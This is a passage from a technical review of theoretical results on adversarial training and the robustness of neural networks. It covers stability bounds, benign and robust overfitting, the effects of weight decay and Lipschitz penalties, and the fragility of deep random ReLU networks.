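The middle term comes from the example that differs. It has weight $1/n$ in the loss, so it can push the two runs apart by at most about $\eta/n$ per step. In adversarial training, the other examples can also push the runs apart, which they could not do if the loss were smooth and convex. A tiny difference in the weights may make the attack produce a completely different perturbation. This can add about $\eta^2$ to the squared distance at each step, so the distance after $T$ steps can reach about $\eta\sqrt T$. An imprecise attack adds $\eta\beta$ per step, which gives the last term. The proof also needs a width of at least order $\eta^2T^2$, so that the loss is close enough to convex for the whole run.

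With steps of size about $1/\sqrt T$, all three terms stay bounded as long as $T$ is at most of order $n^2$ and $1/\beta^2$. The best network along the way then has an expected robust loss of at most

$$1.1\,L_{\text{rob}}(W)+O\!\left(\frac{1+\|W-W_0\|^2}{\sqrt T}\right)$$

for any reference weights $W$, where $W_0$ is the starting point. For 1,000 examples, one can take a million steps with a million neurons and an attack accurate to 0.001, and the second term is then about 0.001, ignoring constants. If each step uses a fresh example instead, the same accuracy takes a million examples but only a million attacks, compared with a billion in the first case.

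These formulas don't contain the attack radius, and they hold for any data distribution. But the guarantee is only as good as the reference network, and a larger radius makes it harder to find one with a small robust loss. An earlier paper, *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), gives a bound for more general losses with an extra term of order $\eta T r$, where $r$ is the radius. This term is larger than $\eta\sqrt T$ when $r$ exceeds $1/\sqrt T$, which is only 0.01 after 10,000 steps. For smaller radii the older bound is better, and it approaches the bound for clean training as $r$ goes to zero.

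The reference network must also be close to the initial weights $W_0$. If $\|W-W_0\|$ is of constant size, a typical neuron moves by only about $1/\sqrt m$. Lazily trained ReLU networks that start from ordinary random weights remain fragile when their neurons move about this far. Zhang and colleagues allow any starting point, so their theorem is more promising for a network that already has useful features, such as a pre-trained one. They also show that smoothing the robust loss removes the $\eta\sqrt T$ term, but each step then requires solving a smaller training problem.

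Stopping early can be necessary even without adversarial training. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, analysed clean training in the lazy regime for regression with noisy labels, using networks with at least two hidden layers. If the target function has $s\ge1$ derivatives, in an average sense, the best possible squared error under attack is of order

$$r^2+n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

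The second term is the error of ordinary regression, so robustness takes no additional examples here. However, more data can't reduce the first term. Gradient flow reaches this rate if it stops at the right time. If it continues until the network fits the noisy labels exactly, the error under attack diverges.

### When fitting wrong labels does no harm

A classifier can sometimes fit wrong training labels robustly and still resist attacks on new examples. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024) proved this for two-layer networks, including ReLU networks, in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. Their inputs form two clusters centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, one per class, with noise of length about $\sqrt d$, and a share $p$ of the labels may be wrong. The theorem assumes that $p$ is small, that the attack always finds the worst perturbation, and that its radius satisfies $r\le\|\mu\|$.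 The dimension $d$ must also be very large, at least a constant times both $n\|\mu\|^2$ and $n^2(\ln n+r^2)$. For ReLU, $\|\mu\|^2$ must also be at least of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

Adversarial training then classifies every training example as labelled, wrong labels included, under every allowed perturbation. On new examples the clean error is at most $p$ plus a term that is exponentially small in $n\|\mu\|^4/d$. The robust error is also close to $p$ if

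$$\frac{r}{\|\mu\|}\le c\,\sqrt{\frac{n\|\mu\|^2}{d}}$$

for a small constant $c$, with some room to spare. Since the labels themselves are wrong with probability up to $p$, one can hardly hope for less. At $r\ge\|\mu\|$ every classifier has a robust error of at least one half.

High dimension makes this possible because it makes the noise vectors of different examples nearly orthogonal. The network can therefore fit a wrongly labeled example through that example's own noise, with little effect on anything else. All the examples share the direction $\mu$, and most of them have the right label, so the network learns $\mu$ correctly.

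The theorem requires about a billion steps, ignoring constants, to bring the robust training loss down to 0.1 when $n=100$, $d=100{,}000$, $\|\mu\|^2=1{,}000$ and the step size is the largest permitted. Experiments needed far fewer steps. Networks with 1,000 ReLU neurons, trained on 100 examples in 1,000 dimensions with 10% wrong labels, fitted the whole training set robustly within 1,000 steps. Their robust test error under PGD settled near 10% for a radius of $0.1\|\mu\|$. The dimension in these experiments was well below the $n^2$ that the theorem requires.

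This result shows that adversarial training does no harm on such data, but it does not show that adversarial training is necessary. Wang and colleagues prove the result by showing that adversarial training stays close to clean training when the perturbation radius is moderate. When each class has only one cluster, feature averaging does not reduce robustness.

### When robust training leads to memorization

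On photographs the outcome is often worse, with robust test error staying high while robust training error keeps falling, which is called robust overfitting. Li and Li, whose 2025 paper also contains the exponential size bound, derived robust overfitting by analyzing the steps of gradient descent. Each of their inputs consists of patches. One patch is the signal $\alpha y w^*$, where $w^*$ is a fixed vector of length 1, and the others contain noise orthogonal to $w^*$. The attacker may change only the signal patch, and only along $w^*$, by at most $r$, which is just below $\alpha$. This can shrink the signal from $\alpha$ to $\alpha-r$, a factor of about $\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. A robust classifier still exists, since the sign of the remaining signal gives the label.

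The network has two layers and is convolutional, and its neurons output $\max(0,z)^q$, with $q=3$ for example. At first its filters grow along $w^*$ until the clean signal is strong enough to classify unperturbed inputs. An attack makes the signal $\sqrt d$ times weaker, which makes the neurons' response $d^{q/2}$ times weaker, or 1,000 times weaker when $d=100$ and $q=3$. The perturbed examples therefore do almost nothing to help the network learn $w^*$ better. The attack doesn't change their noise patches, so the network learns those instead, one example at a time, until it classifies every perturbed training example correctly.

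A new example has different noise from the training examples. The network can still classify it by its signal when there is no attack, but under attack it has no usable feature left. The theorem gives a robust test error of at least about one half, while clean test error and robust training error are both close to zero.

In a simulation with 20 training examples, the network reached 98.5% clean test accuracy and 100% robust training accuracy, but only 17.5% robust test accuracy. This result is weaker support than it seems, because the attack radius was equal to $\alpha$. At that radius, the attacker could erase the signal completely, so no classifier could have had a robust accuracy above 50%.

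In both theorems the network memorizes noise, but the attack leaves most of the signal intact in the benign case and almost none of it here. More training examples should help the network learn the signal before it memorizes the noise. Every example contains the same signal, but each noise vector occurs in only one, so the time to memorize a noise vector grows in proportion to $n$. Li and Li don't give the number of examples at which the network would learn the signal first.

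### Why the last part of the margin takes so long

The two-neuron example of Smorodinsky and colleagues isolates the number of steps, since clean training there has only two points to fit. Let $s_1=w_1+b_1$ be the first neuron's output at $x=1$, and let $s_2=b_2-w_2$ be the second neuron's output at $x=-1$. Once each neuron is off at the other's point, a step of gradient descent on the exponential loss is

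$$s\leftarrow s+\eta e^{-s}$$

for both. So $e^s$ grows by about $\eta$ per step, and both outputs grow like $\ln(\eta t)$.

Each step also changes $w_1$ and $b_1$ by the same amount, so the difference $w_1-b_1$ stays constant, and so does the sum $w_2+b_2$. If we call these constants $a_1$ and $a_2$, the earlier formula for the boundary becomes

$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}=\frac{s_2-s_1+a_1+a_2}{s_1+s_2+a_1-a_2}\;\approx\;\frac{a_1+a_2}{2\ln(\eta t)+a_1-a_2}.$$

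Training divides the initial imbalance $a_1+a_2$ by a number that grows only like $\ln t$, so halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps.

The next table follows these formulas from $w_1=2.85$, $w_2=-0.25$ and zero biases, with $\eta=0.1$. The best boundary is at 0.

| Steps | Boundary $x^*$ |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.21 |
| $10^4$ | 0.15 |
| $10^8$ | 0.07 |
| $10^{16}$ | 0.04 |

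The network starts with the best possible boundary, and training moves the boundary away from that position. The second neuron's output is smaller at first, so its loss is larger and its bias grows faster. For starting weights in this range, Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that the gap is at least $1/(25+5\ln(1+4\eta t))$. This bound is 0.015 after $10^4$ steps, a tenth of the value in the table.

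They also ran 10,000 simulations with ordinary random weights, zero biases and $\eta=0.05$. In 2,368 of them, both points ended up on the right side. The others failed because at least one weight started with the wrong sign. In every successful run, the numerator $b_2-b_1$ settled to its predicted limit, usually within a few hundred thousand steps. In about 10% of these runs, the limit was above 1 in absolute value. A gap of 0.01 then requires a denominator of 100, which takes roughly $10^{44}$ steps to reach.

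Training achieves most of the robustness much sooner, though. By their formula, the median limit is 0.38, which puts the boundary about 0.05 from the best position after 10,000 steps. The nearer point then already has 95% of the best possible distance, so the slow rate matters for the last few per cent. For linear classifiers, faster methods enlarge the steps as the loss falls and can shrink the gap like $1/t$ or even exponentially. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that such large steps could permanently switch off neurons in a ReLU network.

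### What exact learning curves cover

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, derived learning curves for adversarial training of models with a single weight vector and no hidden layer, such as linear and logistic regression. When the data come from a high-dimensional Gaussian mixture and each step uses a new example, the loss under attack follows a system of differential equations.

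For linear regression on data from a single Gaussian, no constant learning rate guarantees that adversarial training makes steady progress towards the most robust weights, even without label noise. Without attacks or label noise, such a rate exists because every example has zero error at the solution, so the steps shrink to zero. With attacks, errors remain even at the best weights, so individual steps can overshoot. Up to constants, the loss changes as it would in ordinary regression with a changing learning rate and a changing penalty on the squared size of the weights.

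## Does weight decay make the trained network more robust?

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a component of the weights persists only if the loss gradient keeps reinforcing it. Weight decay can therefore remove fragility left over from the random initial weights. It can't remove the fragility that clean training produces on sparse coding data, and the theory of margins suggests the same for clustered data.

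Ordinary weight decay adds $\frac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$ to the training loss, where $\lambda$ is its strength. Each step of gradient descent multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ and adds the usual update from the original loss.

### The penalty in the sparse coding theorem

Allen-Zhu and Li's negative theorem already includes weight decay. Their training objective adds $\lambda$ times

$$\tfrac12\|w_i\|^2+\tfrac13\|w_i\|^3$$

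for each pair of neurons, with $\lambda$ equal to $1/d$ up to a very slowly growing factor. The squared term is ordinary weight decay. The cubed term imitates the effect of weight decay in networks with batch normalization, a technique that rescales the neurons' inputs during training. The purpose of the penalty is to guard against overfitting.

The gradient of this penalty is $(1+\|w_i\|)\,w_i$, which points along the weight vector. The penalty therefore shrinks the main feature and the dense mixture by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. In the example with $d=10{,}000$ and $k=27$, removing the whole mixture would lower the squared norm by only about 7%.

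Meanwhile, the loss gradient keeps adding to both. By the earlier count, it pushes a specialized pair along its main feature at a rate of about $s/d$, and along each other dictionary vector at about $sk/d^2$, where $s$ is the typical slope of the loss. Each component stops growing when the penalty cancels its push:

$$\text{main feature}\approx\frac{s}{d\,\lambda\,(1+\|w_i\|)},\qquad \text{each mixture coefficient}\approx\frac kd\cdot\frac{s}{d\,\lambda\,(1+\|w_i\|)}.$$

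The strength $\lambda$ cancels from their ratio, which is still $k/d$. A stronger penalty therefore shrinks the whole neuron without changing this ratio. A very strong penalty would also destroy clean accuracy by pushing the signals below the thresholds.

Training longer doesn't help either. With $\lambda=1/d$, a component that the loss gradient didn't replenish would shrink to less than 0.005% of its size within $10d/\eta$ steps. The theorem covers far longer training runs, and the mixtures are still present in them.

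Allen-Zhu and Li describe the robust network as another global minimizer of the clean training objective. This is true in the limit without a penalty, because scaling up a network that classifies everything correctly brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. But a network of pure features can't minimize the penalized objective. Adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the mixture to a pure neuron lowers the loss in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and raises the squared norm only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so the objective falls when $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

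### Weight decay and the margin problem

Weight decay also has a close connection to the margin problem, whose KKT points are all fragile on nearly orthogonal data. At a stationary point of the loss plus $\frac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$, the two gradients cancel, so

$$\theta=\frac1{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i),\qquad s_i=\frac1{1+e^{\,y_if_\theta(x_i)}}.$$

The weight vector $w_j$ of a single neuron is therefore $v_j/(n\lambda)$ times the sum of $s_i\,y_i\,x_i$ over the examples that activate the neuron. At a KKT point, $w_j$ has the same form, with the multiplier of example $i$ in place of $s_i/(n\lambda)$. Allen-Zhu and Li's cubed term would change only the length of $w_j$ in this formula.

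One part of the fragility proof therefore holds at any strength of weight decay. On nearly orthogonal data, every nonzero neuron has a component along $u=\sum_i y_ix_i$, with the sign of its output weight, because all the coefficients $s_i$ are positive. But the proof also needs every example to have the same margin, which the stationarity condition alone doesn't guarantee. At a KKT point, any example with more than the smallest margin has a multiplier of exactly zero. With weight decay, $s_i$ only falls from 0.0067 at a margin of 5 to 0.0025 at a margin of 6. So the stationarity condition gives the harmful direction but no general bound on the length of the perturbation.

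The equations can be solved exactly in a symmetric case, such as the earlier one with 2,500 orthogonal examples of length 100, half with each label, and a network with one neuron per class and no biases. Within a class, an example with a larger margin would need a larger $s_i$, but $s_i$ falls as the margin grows, so all the margins must be equal. The equations for the two layers together then give $s_i=0.71\lambda$. The margin is 4.9 for $\lambda=0.01$ and 9.6 for $\lambda=0.0001$. In both cases the decision boundary is 2 away from each example, compared with at least 25 for the robust network built by hand. Weight decay therefore changes the size of the output here but not the robustness, until $\lambda$ reaches 0.71 and the weights collapse to zero.

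Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, describe what to expect more generally when weight decay is weak. They use a theory of smooth networks, which predicts that the weights eventually approach the direction of a KKT point and that, for two layers, their squared length settles at about $\ln(1/\lambda)$. They present this as a heuristic for ReLU networks, which aren't smooth. The symmetric example is consistent with this, since dividing $\lambda$ by 100 raised the margin by $\ln100\approx4.6$.

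### Weights that clean training never changes

Weight decay does help when all the training inputs lie in a proper linear subspace of the input space. Let $d_\perp$ be the number of dimensions orthogonal to this subspace. Every update from the loss is a linear combination of training inputs, so it lies in the subspace too. Without weight decay, the component of each weight vector orthogonal to the subspace therefore keeps its random initial value, however long training lasts.

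Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that this makes the trained network fragile. Their network has no biases, initial hidden weights of variance $1/d$ and fixed output weights of $\pm1/\sqrt m$. If a share $a$ of the neurons is on at some input in the subspace, then with high probability the part of the input gradient that points off the subspace has a length between

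$$\sqrt{\frac{a\,d_\perp}{2d}}\quad\text{and}\quad\sqrt{\frac{2a\,d_\perp}{d}}.$$

For $d=10{,}000$, $d_\perp=9{,}000$ and half the neurons on, these limits are 0.47 and 0.95, and the typical length is 0.67. If the network were linear around the input, an output of 5 would reach zero after a step of about 7.5, which is 7.5% of the input's length if its norm is 100. Such a step moves the input away from the examples of both classes, so the data give no reason for the label to change.

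A second theorem proves that a harmful perturbation exists. A single direction works for every input in the subspace, apart from its sign and length, and the length is at most

$$8\sqrt2\,|f(x)|\,\frac m{m'}\,\sqrt{\frac d{d_\perp}},$$

where $m'$ is the number of active neurons whose output weights have the opposite sign to the prediction. There is no restriction on the number of training examples or their arrangement within the subspace. However, the theorem requires $d_\perp\ge32(m-1)\ln(m^2d)$, which allows at most 19 neurons in the example. With a quarter of the neurons counted in $m'$, the bound for an output of 5 is about 240, more than twice the length of the input. The result becomes informative only at larger $d$, because inputs grow like $\sqrt d$, while the smallest margin after polynomially many steps is at most of order $\ln^2d$.

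As with an untrained network, the perturbation shouldn't transfer to a network with a different random initialization, because the harmful direction comes only from the initial weights.

With weight decay, only the penalty changes the unused part of a weight vector. After $T$ steps, that part is exactly $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ times its initial value. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.001$, each step multiplies it by 0.9999. In the example, its initial length is about 0.95.

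| Steps | Length of the unused part |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.35 |
| 46,000 | 0.0095 |

If the weights inside the subspace are held fixed, shrinking the weights' unused part by a factor of 100 has the same effect on the output as shrinking an off-subspace perturbation by that factor, so the distance to the boundary in those directions becomes exactly 100 times as long. Melamed and colleagues state their result for the gradient, whose off-subspace part falls below $1/\sqrt d$ once $(1-\eta\lambda)^T\le1/\sqrt{2d}$, which takes about 50,000 steps here.

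Smaller initial weights have the same effect without weight decay. Reducing their standard deviation from $1/\sqrt d$ to $1/(\sqrt2\,d)$, a factor of 141 in the example, gives the same bound on the gradient. But inside the subspace, small initial weights are one of the conditions under which clean training leads to feature averaging.

Melamed and colleagues tested weight decay only on tiny data sets, such as seven points on a line in the plane. With default settings, the decision boundary of a network with 100 hidden neurons ran close to the points, on either side of the line. Weight decay moved the boundary much further away, and so did initial weights a third as large. In a larger test, they projected MNIST images onto their 32 main directions of variation, a subspace of the 784-dimensional pixel space, and varied the size of the first layer's initial weights in a three-layer network. With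 smaller initial weights, PGD attacks that could leave this subspace needed larger perturbations, while attacks confined to it needed perturbations of about the same size.

### Local complexity and late gains in robustness

Patel and Montúfar studied a possible link between weight decay and robustness through what they call local complexity. A ReLU network has a crease wherever a neuron switches on or off, and local complexity measures how densely the creases lie around the data after one adds a little random noise to the biases. For a two-layer network it is

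$$\frac1{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^m\mathbb E_x\Big[\|w_j\|\,e^{-(w_j\cdot x+b_j)^2/(2\sigma^2)}\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise.

They argue, again heuristically, that weight decay keeps this quantity below a multiple of $\ln(1/\lambda)$ late in training. In their experiments, networks with stronger weight decay ended up with lower local complexity, and a straight-line fit against the theoretical bound explained 70% of the variation. The drop in complexity late in training also tended to come earlier when weight decay was stronger.

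Other runs, with four-layer networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images, connect the drop in local complexity to robustness. When the initial weights were twice the usual size, local complexity and the average length of the input gradient fell together long after training began, and accuracy under attack rose. With initial weights of the usual size, robustness still rose as complexity fell, but the average gradient length no longer followed complexity. A flatter function therefore doesn't fully explain the gain in robustness.

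This is weak evidence that weight decay itself improves robustness, since the two links come from separate comparisons. Local complexity also depends on the scale of the weights. Shrinking all the hidden weights and biases by the same factor brings it towards zero if $\sigma$ stays the same, even though every crease and predicted label is unchanged. Some of its correlation with weight decay may therefore reflect only smaller weights.

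### Penalizing the Lipschitz constant instead

Penalizing the network's Lipschitz constant is more direct. Weight decay already does this crudely, because $\frac12\|\theta\|^2$ is an upper bound on that constant. The next table compares the bound with the constant for $K=100$ orthogonal cluster centres of length 1, half in each class. Each network outputs $+1$ or $-1$ at every centre, and the norm is the smallest that rescaling the neurons allows.

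| Network | $\frac12\|\theta\|^2$ | Lipschitz constant | Distance from a centre to the boundary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One neuron per class | 14 | 10 | 0.10 |
| One neuron per centre, no biases | 100 | 10 | 0.14 |
| One neuron per centre, with thresholds | 224 | 20 | 0.50 |

Weight decay strongly favours the class averages, which are the least robust. The Lipschitz constant doesn't distinguish between the first two networks, and it is highest for the thresholded network, which is the most robust. Near the data, the thresholded network's output changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. Its Lipschitz constant is 20 because some inputs far from the data switch on all 100 neurons at once. Penalising the Lipschitz constant would therefore also favour a fragile network over this robust one.

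Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, developed a better way to train two-layer ReLU networks with such a penalty. Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is intractable in general, so they penalize $\rho$, where $\sqrt\rho$ is an efficiently computable upper bound on the constant. The training problem is still not convex, so they start from a trained network and fix its output weights, the on-off pattern of every neuron on the training set, and some auxiliary variables in the bound. The remaining problem is convex, and a standard solver finds its exact optimum. Updating the auxiliary variables and solving again never raises the penalized objective, so the final network's objective is no higher than the starting network's. This guarantee does not cover the error under attack.

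Their experiments used regression tasks and networks with 100 hidden neurons. On average, their method lowered the Lipschitz-penalized objective by 4% to 7% compared with an existing method for the same problem. They then measured the squared error on clean inputs and under PGD attacks of two sizes. In eight combinations of data set and starting network, their method alone had the lowest median error on clean inputs and under both attacks. Five of those eight started from networks trained with ordinary weight decay. The improvement didn't appear on every data set, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty because the new method also optimizes more thoroughly.

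### How much the data vary in the harmful direction

Real inputs rarely leave a direction completely unused. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, shows what to expect in between. If the inputs have variance $c$ along one of their principal directions, weight decay multiplies the fitted coefficient there by

$$\frac{c}{c+\lambda}.$$

According to Melamed and colleagues, 153 of the 784 principal directions contain 95% of the variance of MNIST. The average variance in the other 631 directions is about 78 times smaller. If $\lambda$ is a tenth of the average variance in the leading directions, a coefficient in a typical leading direction keeps 91% of its size and one in a typical remaining direction keeps 11%. Weight decay can therefore remove much of a network's sensitivity to changes that hardly occur in the data, while only slightly reducing its sensitivity to other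 changes.

Sparse coding data lack this contrast because their variance is of order $1/d$ in every direction, including the harmful direction $Mw^*$, so there is no reason to expect weight decay to shrink the mixture more than the main features. On clustered data, the harmful direction is the difference between the class averages, which the network uses to tell the classes apart. Weight decay can remove random leftovers from initialization, but in both of these cases the network keeps learning the harmful component during clean training, and removing it requires changing the examples, the labels or the network.

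## Do the results carry over to deeper networks?

Gradient flow converges to KKT points at any depth, under conditions on the architecture, and Gao and colleagues' convergence theorem for adversarial training covers networks with many layers as long as the weights stay near their starting values. But the proofs that trained networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations rely on the two-layer structure. For deep networks that learn features, most of the evidence comes from experiments.

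### Where the margin argument stops

The theorems of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky require a homogeneous network. A ReLU network with $H$ hidden layers and no biases is homogeneous because multiplying all its parameters by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^{H+1}$. Biases after the first layer break this scaling. In a network with two hidden layers, for example, doubling every parameter quadruples the weighted input to the second hidden layer but only doubles the biases added to it. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also break the scaling because the two parts scale by different powers of $\alpha$, so the theorems don't cover a standard ResNet.

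The fragility proof of Vardi and colleagues fails at a different step. At a KKT point of a deep network without biases, a first-layer neuron has the weights

$$w_j=\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,s_{ij}\,g_{ij}\,x_i,$$

where $g_{ij}$ is the rate at which the output rises with neuron $j$'s signal at example $i$. In a two-layer network, $g_{ij}$ is the output weight $v_j$ for every example. For orthogonal examples of length $\sqrt d$, the component of $w_j$ along the harmful direction $u=\sum_i y_ix_i$ is proportional to $\sum_i\lambda_i s_{ij}g_{ij}$. With two layers all the terms have the same sign, so they add up.

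With more layers, $g_{ij}$ can change sign from one example to the next. Suppose the later layers compute $|h_1-h_2|$ from two first-layer signals, which takes two ReLU neurons. Raising $h_1$ then raises the output on examples where $h_1$ is larger and lowers it where $h_2$ is larger. The terms can cancel, and the proof no longer gives a single direction that harms every example. But they don't have to cancel, so deep networks could still be just as fragile.

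### Random weights at moderate and extreme depth

The two-layer result carries over to deeper networks that have not been trained. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) studies networks with Gaussian weights, no biases, and a fixed depth as the widths grow. It proves that for any fixed nonzero input, one gradient step on the input very probably flips the sign of the output. The step's length is at most a constant times the input's length divided by $\sqrt d$. The layer widths may come in any order, provided that the narrowest layer (counting the input) is wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest.

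Before training, depth has little effect on robustness because the gradient at a fixed input $x$ points in a uniformly random direction, however many layers the network has. If the network were linear around $x$, its robust radius would therefore be about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, as with one hidden layer.

Most of the proof shows that the network is nearly linear over such a short distance. Bartlett and colleagues write the change in the gradient as a sum with one term per hidden layer. Each term measures the effect of the neurons that switch on or off in that layer. They bound each term with a fine grid of perturbations, as in the two-layer proof. The narrowest layer up to that point limits how many dimensions the perturbed signals can occupy, so a grid in that layer is enough, even if the next layer is much wider.

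The required width grows quickly with depth. The proof requires the narrowest layer to have at least about $(H\ln m_{\max})^{240H}$ neurons, where $m_{\max}$ is the largest width. For two equally wide hidden layers, this means widths of around $10^{1890}$, ignoring constants. The evidence that deeper random networks of realistic size are fragile therefore comes from simulations that Bubeck and colleagues ran in 2021.

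A bound in the other direction comes from Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, last revised in October 2026. They scale the weights so that the output is typically about as large as the input is long. For $H$ hidden layers of equal width $m$ and no biases, the $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant is then, up to a constant factor and with high probability,

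$$\sqrt{d\,(1+\ln H)}.$$

Therefore, a perturbation much shorter than $\|x\|/\sqrt{d(1+\ln H)}$ cannot flip a typical output. This guaranteed radius is only 2.4 times smaller with 100 hidden layers than with one. For a fixed depth, the guaranteed radius has the same order as the length of the harmful gradient step, so the robust radius of a random network has order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$.

The width must be at least of order $dH^6(1+\ln H)$. For 784 pixels and ten hidden layers, that is about 2.6 billion neurons per layer, ignoring constants. Adding biases to a network can't lower its Lipschitz constant. Dirksen and colleagues prove an upper bound on this constant of order $\sqrt d\,(\sqrt H+\sqrt{\ln m})$ when the biases come from a fixed symmetric distribution with a bounded density and light tails. This bound grows much faster with depth than their lower bound.

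At extreme depth, adversarial examples disappear because the network gives every input the same label, which also makes it useless as a classifier. Bartlett and colleagues showed that if the number of hidden layers $H$ is at least $d^3$ and the width $m$ is between $(Hd)^{20}$ and $e^{\sqrt H}$, then with probability at least 0.9 the output is nearly the same for every input of length 1. At $d=100$, this requires at least a million hidden layers, each with at least $10^{160}$ neurons.

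The output becomes constant because each random layer turns different inputs towards each other. If the angle between two signals is $\theta$, the cosine of the angle after the next wide ReLU layer is about

$$\frac{\sin\theta}{\pi}+\Big(1-\frac\theta\pi\Big)\cos\theta.$$

Two inputs at right angles are 71 degrees apart after one layer, 60 after two and about 5 after 100.

The Lipschitz constant does not reflect this, since it is slightly larger at a depth of $d^3$ than in a shallow network, even though no perturbation can change the label at that depth. The gradient at any given point is also about as large, relative to the output, as in a shallow network. It must therefore change direction so often that its effects cancel along any path between two inputs with the same norm. A large gradient shows that a network is fragile only if the gradient stays roughly the same all the way to the decision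 boundary.

Neither paper proves anything about ReLU networks after training. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether a trained network stays nearly linear, which would make it vulnerable to adversarial examples for the same reason. Dirksen and colleagues mention a recent extension of such Lipschitz bounds to networks trained in the lazy regime, but it needs smooth activations, and its bound grows exponentially with depth.

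### Deep networks without skip connections

Depth can also make adversarial training fail. *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2023) analyses early training in very wide networks, with no assumption about the data. It finds that deep networks without skip connections generally become untrainable because their gradients vanish.

The network has $H$ trainable layers of width $m$ between fixed random input and output layers. Backpropagation through each trainable ReLU layer multiplies the gradient's squared length by $\omega=\sigma_w^2/2$, where $\sigma_w^2/m$ is the variance of the weights. Training starts at $\omega=1$, so the gradient initially keeps its length at any depth. The adversarial part of the loss penalizes the largest change in output that a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can cause. That change is at most proportional to $\varepsilon\,\omega^{H/2}$,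 and Kumano and colleagues replace the loss with this upper bound. Gradient flow then lowers $\omega$ at a constant rate proportional to $\varepsilon/m$.

A small drop in $\omega$ greatly shrinks the gradient in a deep network. At $\omega=0.9$, the squared gradient keeps 81% of its size over two layers but only 0.5% over 50. If a network counts as untrainable once this share is below 0.01%, $\omega$ has to fall to 0.63 with 20 layers and to 0.83 with 50. With a single trainable layer, it would have to fall to 0.0001, so the problem hardly affects two-layer networks. A wider network takes longer to reach this threshold because $\omega$ falls more slowly.

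Skip connections remove the problem because they make the factor per layer $1+\sigma_w^2/2$, which can't fall below 1 however small the weights get. The theorem also assumes small initial weights, so that the gradients don't explode.

The experiments match these predictions. On MNIST with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size 0.3, a 20-layer network without skip connections couldn't fit the training set under adversarial training with 256 neurons per layer, but could with 512. Clean training worked at every depth and width tested.

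The explanation is less certain than the effect. The analysis assumes that the weights remain independent Gaussian variables close to their starting values, which is hard to reconcile with a 37% fall in their variance. When Kumano and colleagues checked the predicted fall on ten-layer networks, the variance changed by only about 0.1% in 2,000 steps. Their formula also omits any effect of the ordinary classification loss on the variance, and this loss might increase the weights again as the outputs shrink. They say that their theorems hold well in practice for widths above about 1,000, but the networks in the example are narrower.

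A second theorem concerns a measure of network capacity called the Fisher–Rao norm. It starts proportional to the depth $H$, but adversarial training reduces it at a rate proportional to $H^2/m$, where $m$ is the width. A network twice as deep therefore needs to be four times as wide to keep the rate the same. Neither theorem establishes whether a network that trains successfully becomes robust.

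### Allen-Zhu and Li's tests on image classifiers

Allen-Zhu and Li tested feature purification on deep networks in 2020. After clean training on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 had 93.9% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255. Adversarial training reached 61.4% robust accuracy when it started from random weights and 61.9% when it started from the clean-trained weights. The difference is about 50 of the 10,000 test images, which could be due to chance.

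The similar results don't show that adversarial training keeps the features learned in clean training, because replacing them all could make the network equally robust. Better evidence is that in AlexNet and ResNet, a typical neuron's clean-trained and robust weights have a cosine of 0.8 or more, even though both point in very different directions from their random starting values. In a ResNet-34 layer with 64 input channels, each filter has 576 weights, so two unrelated filters would have a cosine of only about 0.04.

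The robust filters therefore clearly derive from the clean ones. But at a cosine of 0.8, 36% of a robust filter's squared length is still orthogonal to the clean filter. In the sparse coding example with $d=10{,}000$ and $k=27$, removing the whole dense mixture would leave a cosine of about 0.97, so the image networks may have changed by much more than the theory requires. Any brief retraining that makes small changes should also produce a high cosine. Retraining the same network for equally long on a different task would be a useful control.

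In a later version of the paper, Allen-Zhu and Li showed that adversarial training can work through low-rank updates, which change a weight matrix along only a few directions. This supports their account, but only mildly. In the sparse coding model, every mixture points along the same vector $Mw^*$, so removing the mixtures from all the neurons is a rank-one change. However, low-rank updates are also enough for many other kinds of retraining.

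In the most informative experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li fixed the earlier layers of a network at their robust weights and trained the later layers on clean images. Robust accuracy was still 0%. Clean training made the later layers fragile even when their inputs came from robust features, so the fragility of a clean-trained network can't come only from its early layers, for instance from responding too strongly to fine texture.

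The ResNet result does not contradict *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, which proves that once the neurons are purified, clean training on a new task is enough for robustness. That theorem is about two-layer networks, where only the output weights lie above the purified neurons. The ResNet experiment retrained whole hidden layers, each of which could pick up its own mixtures.

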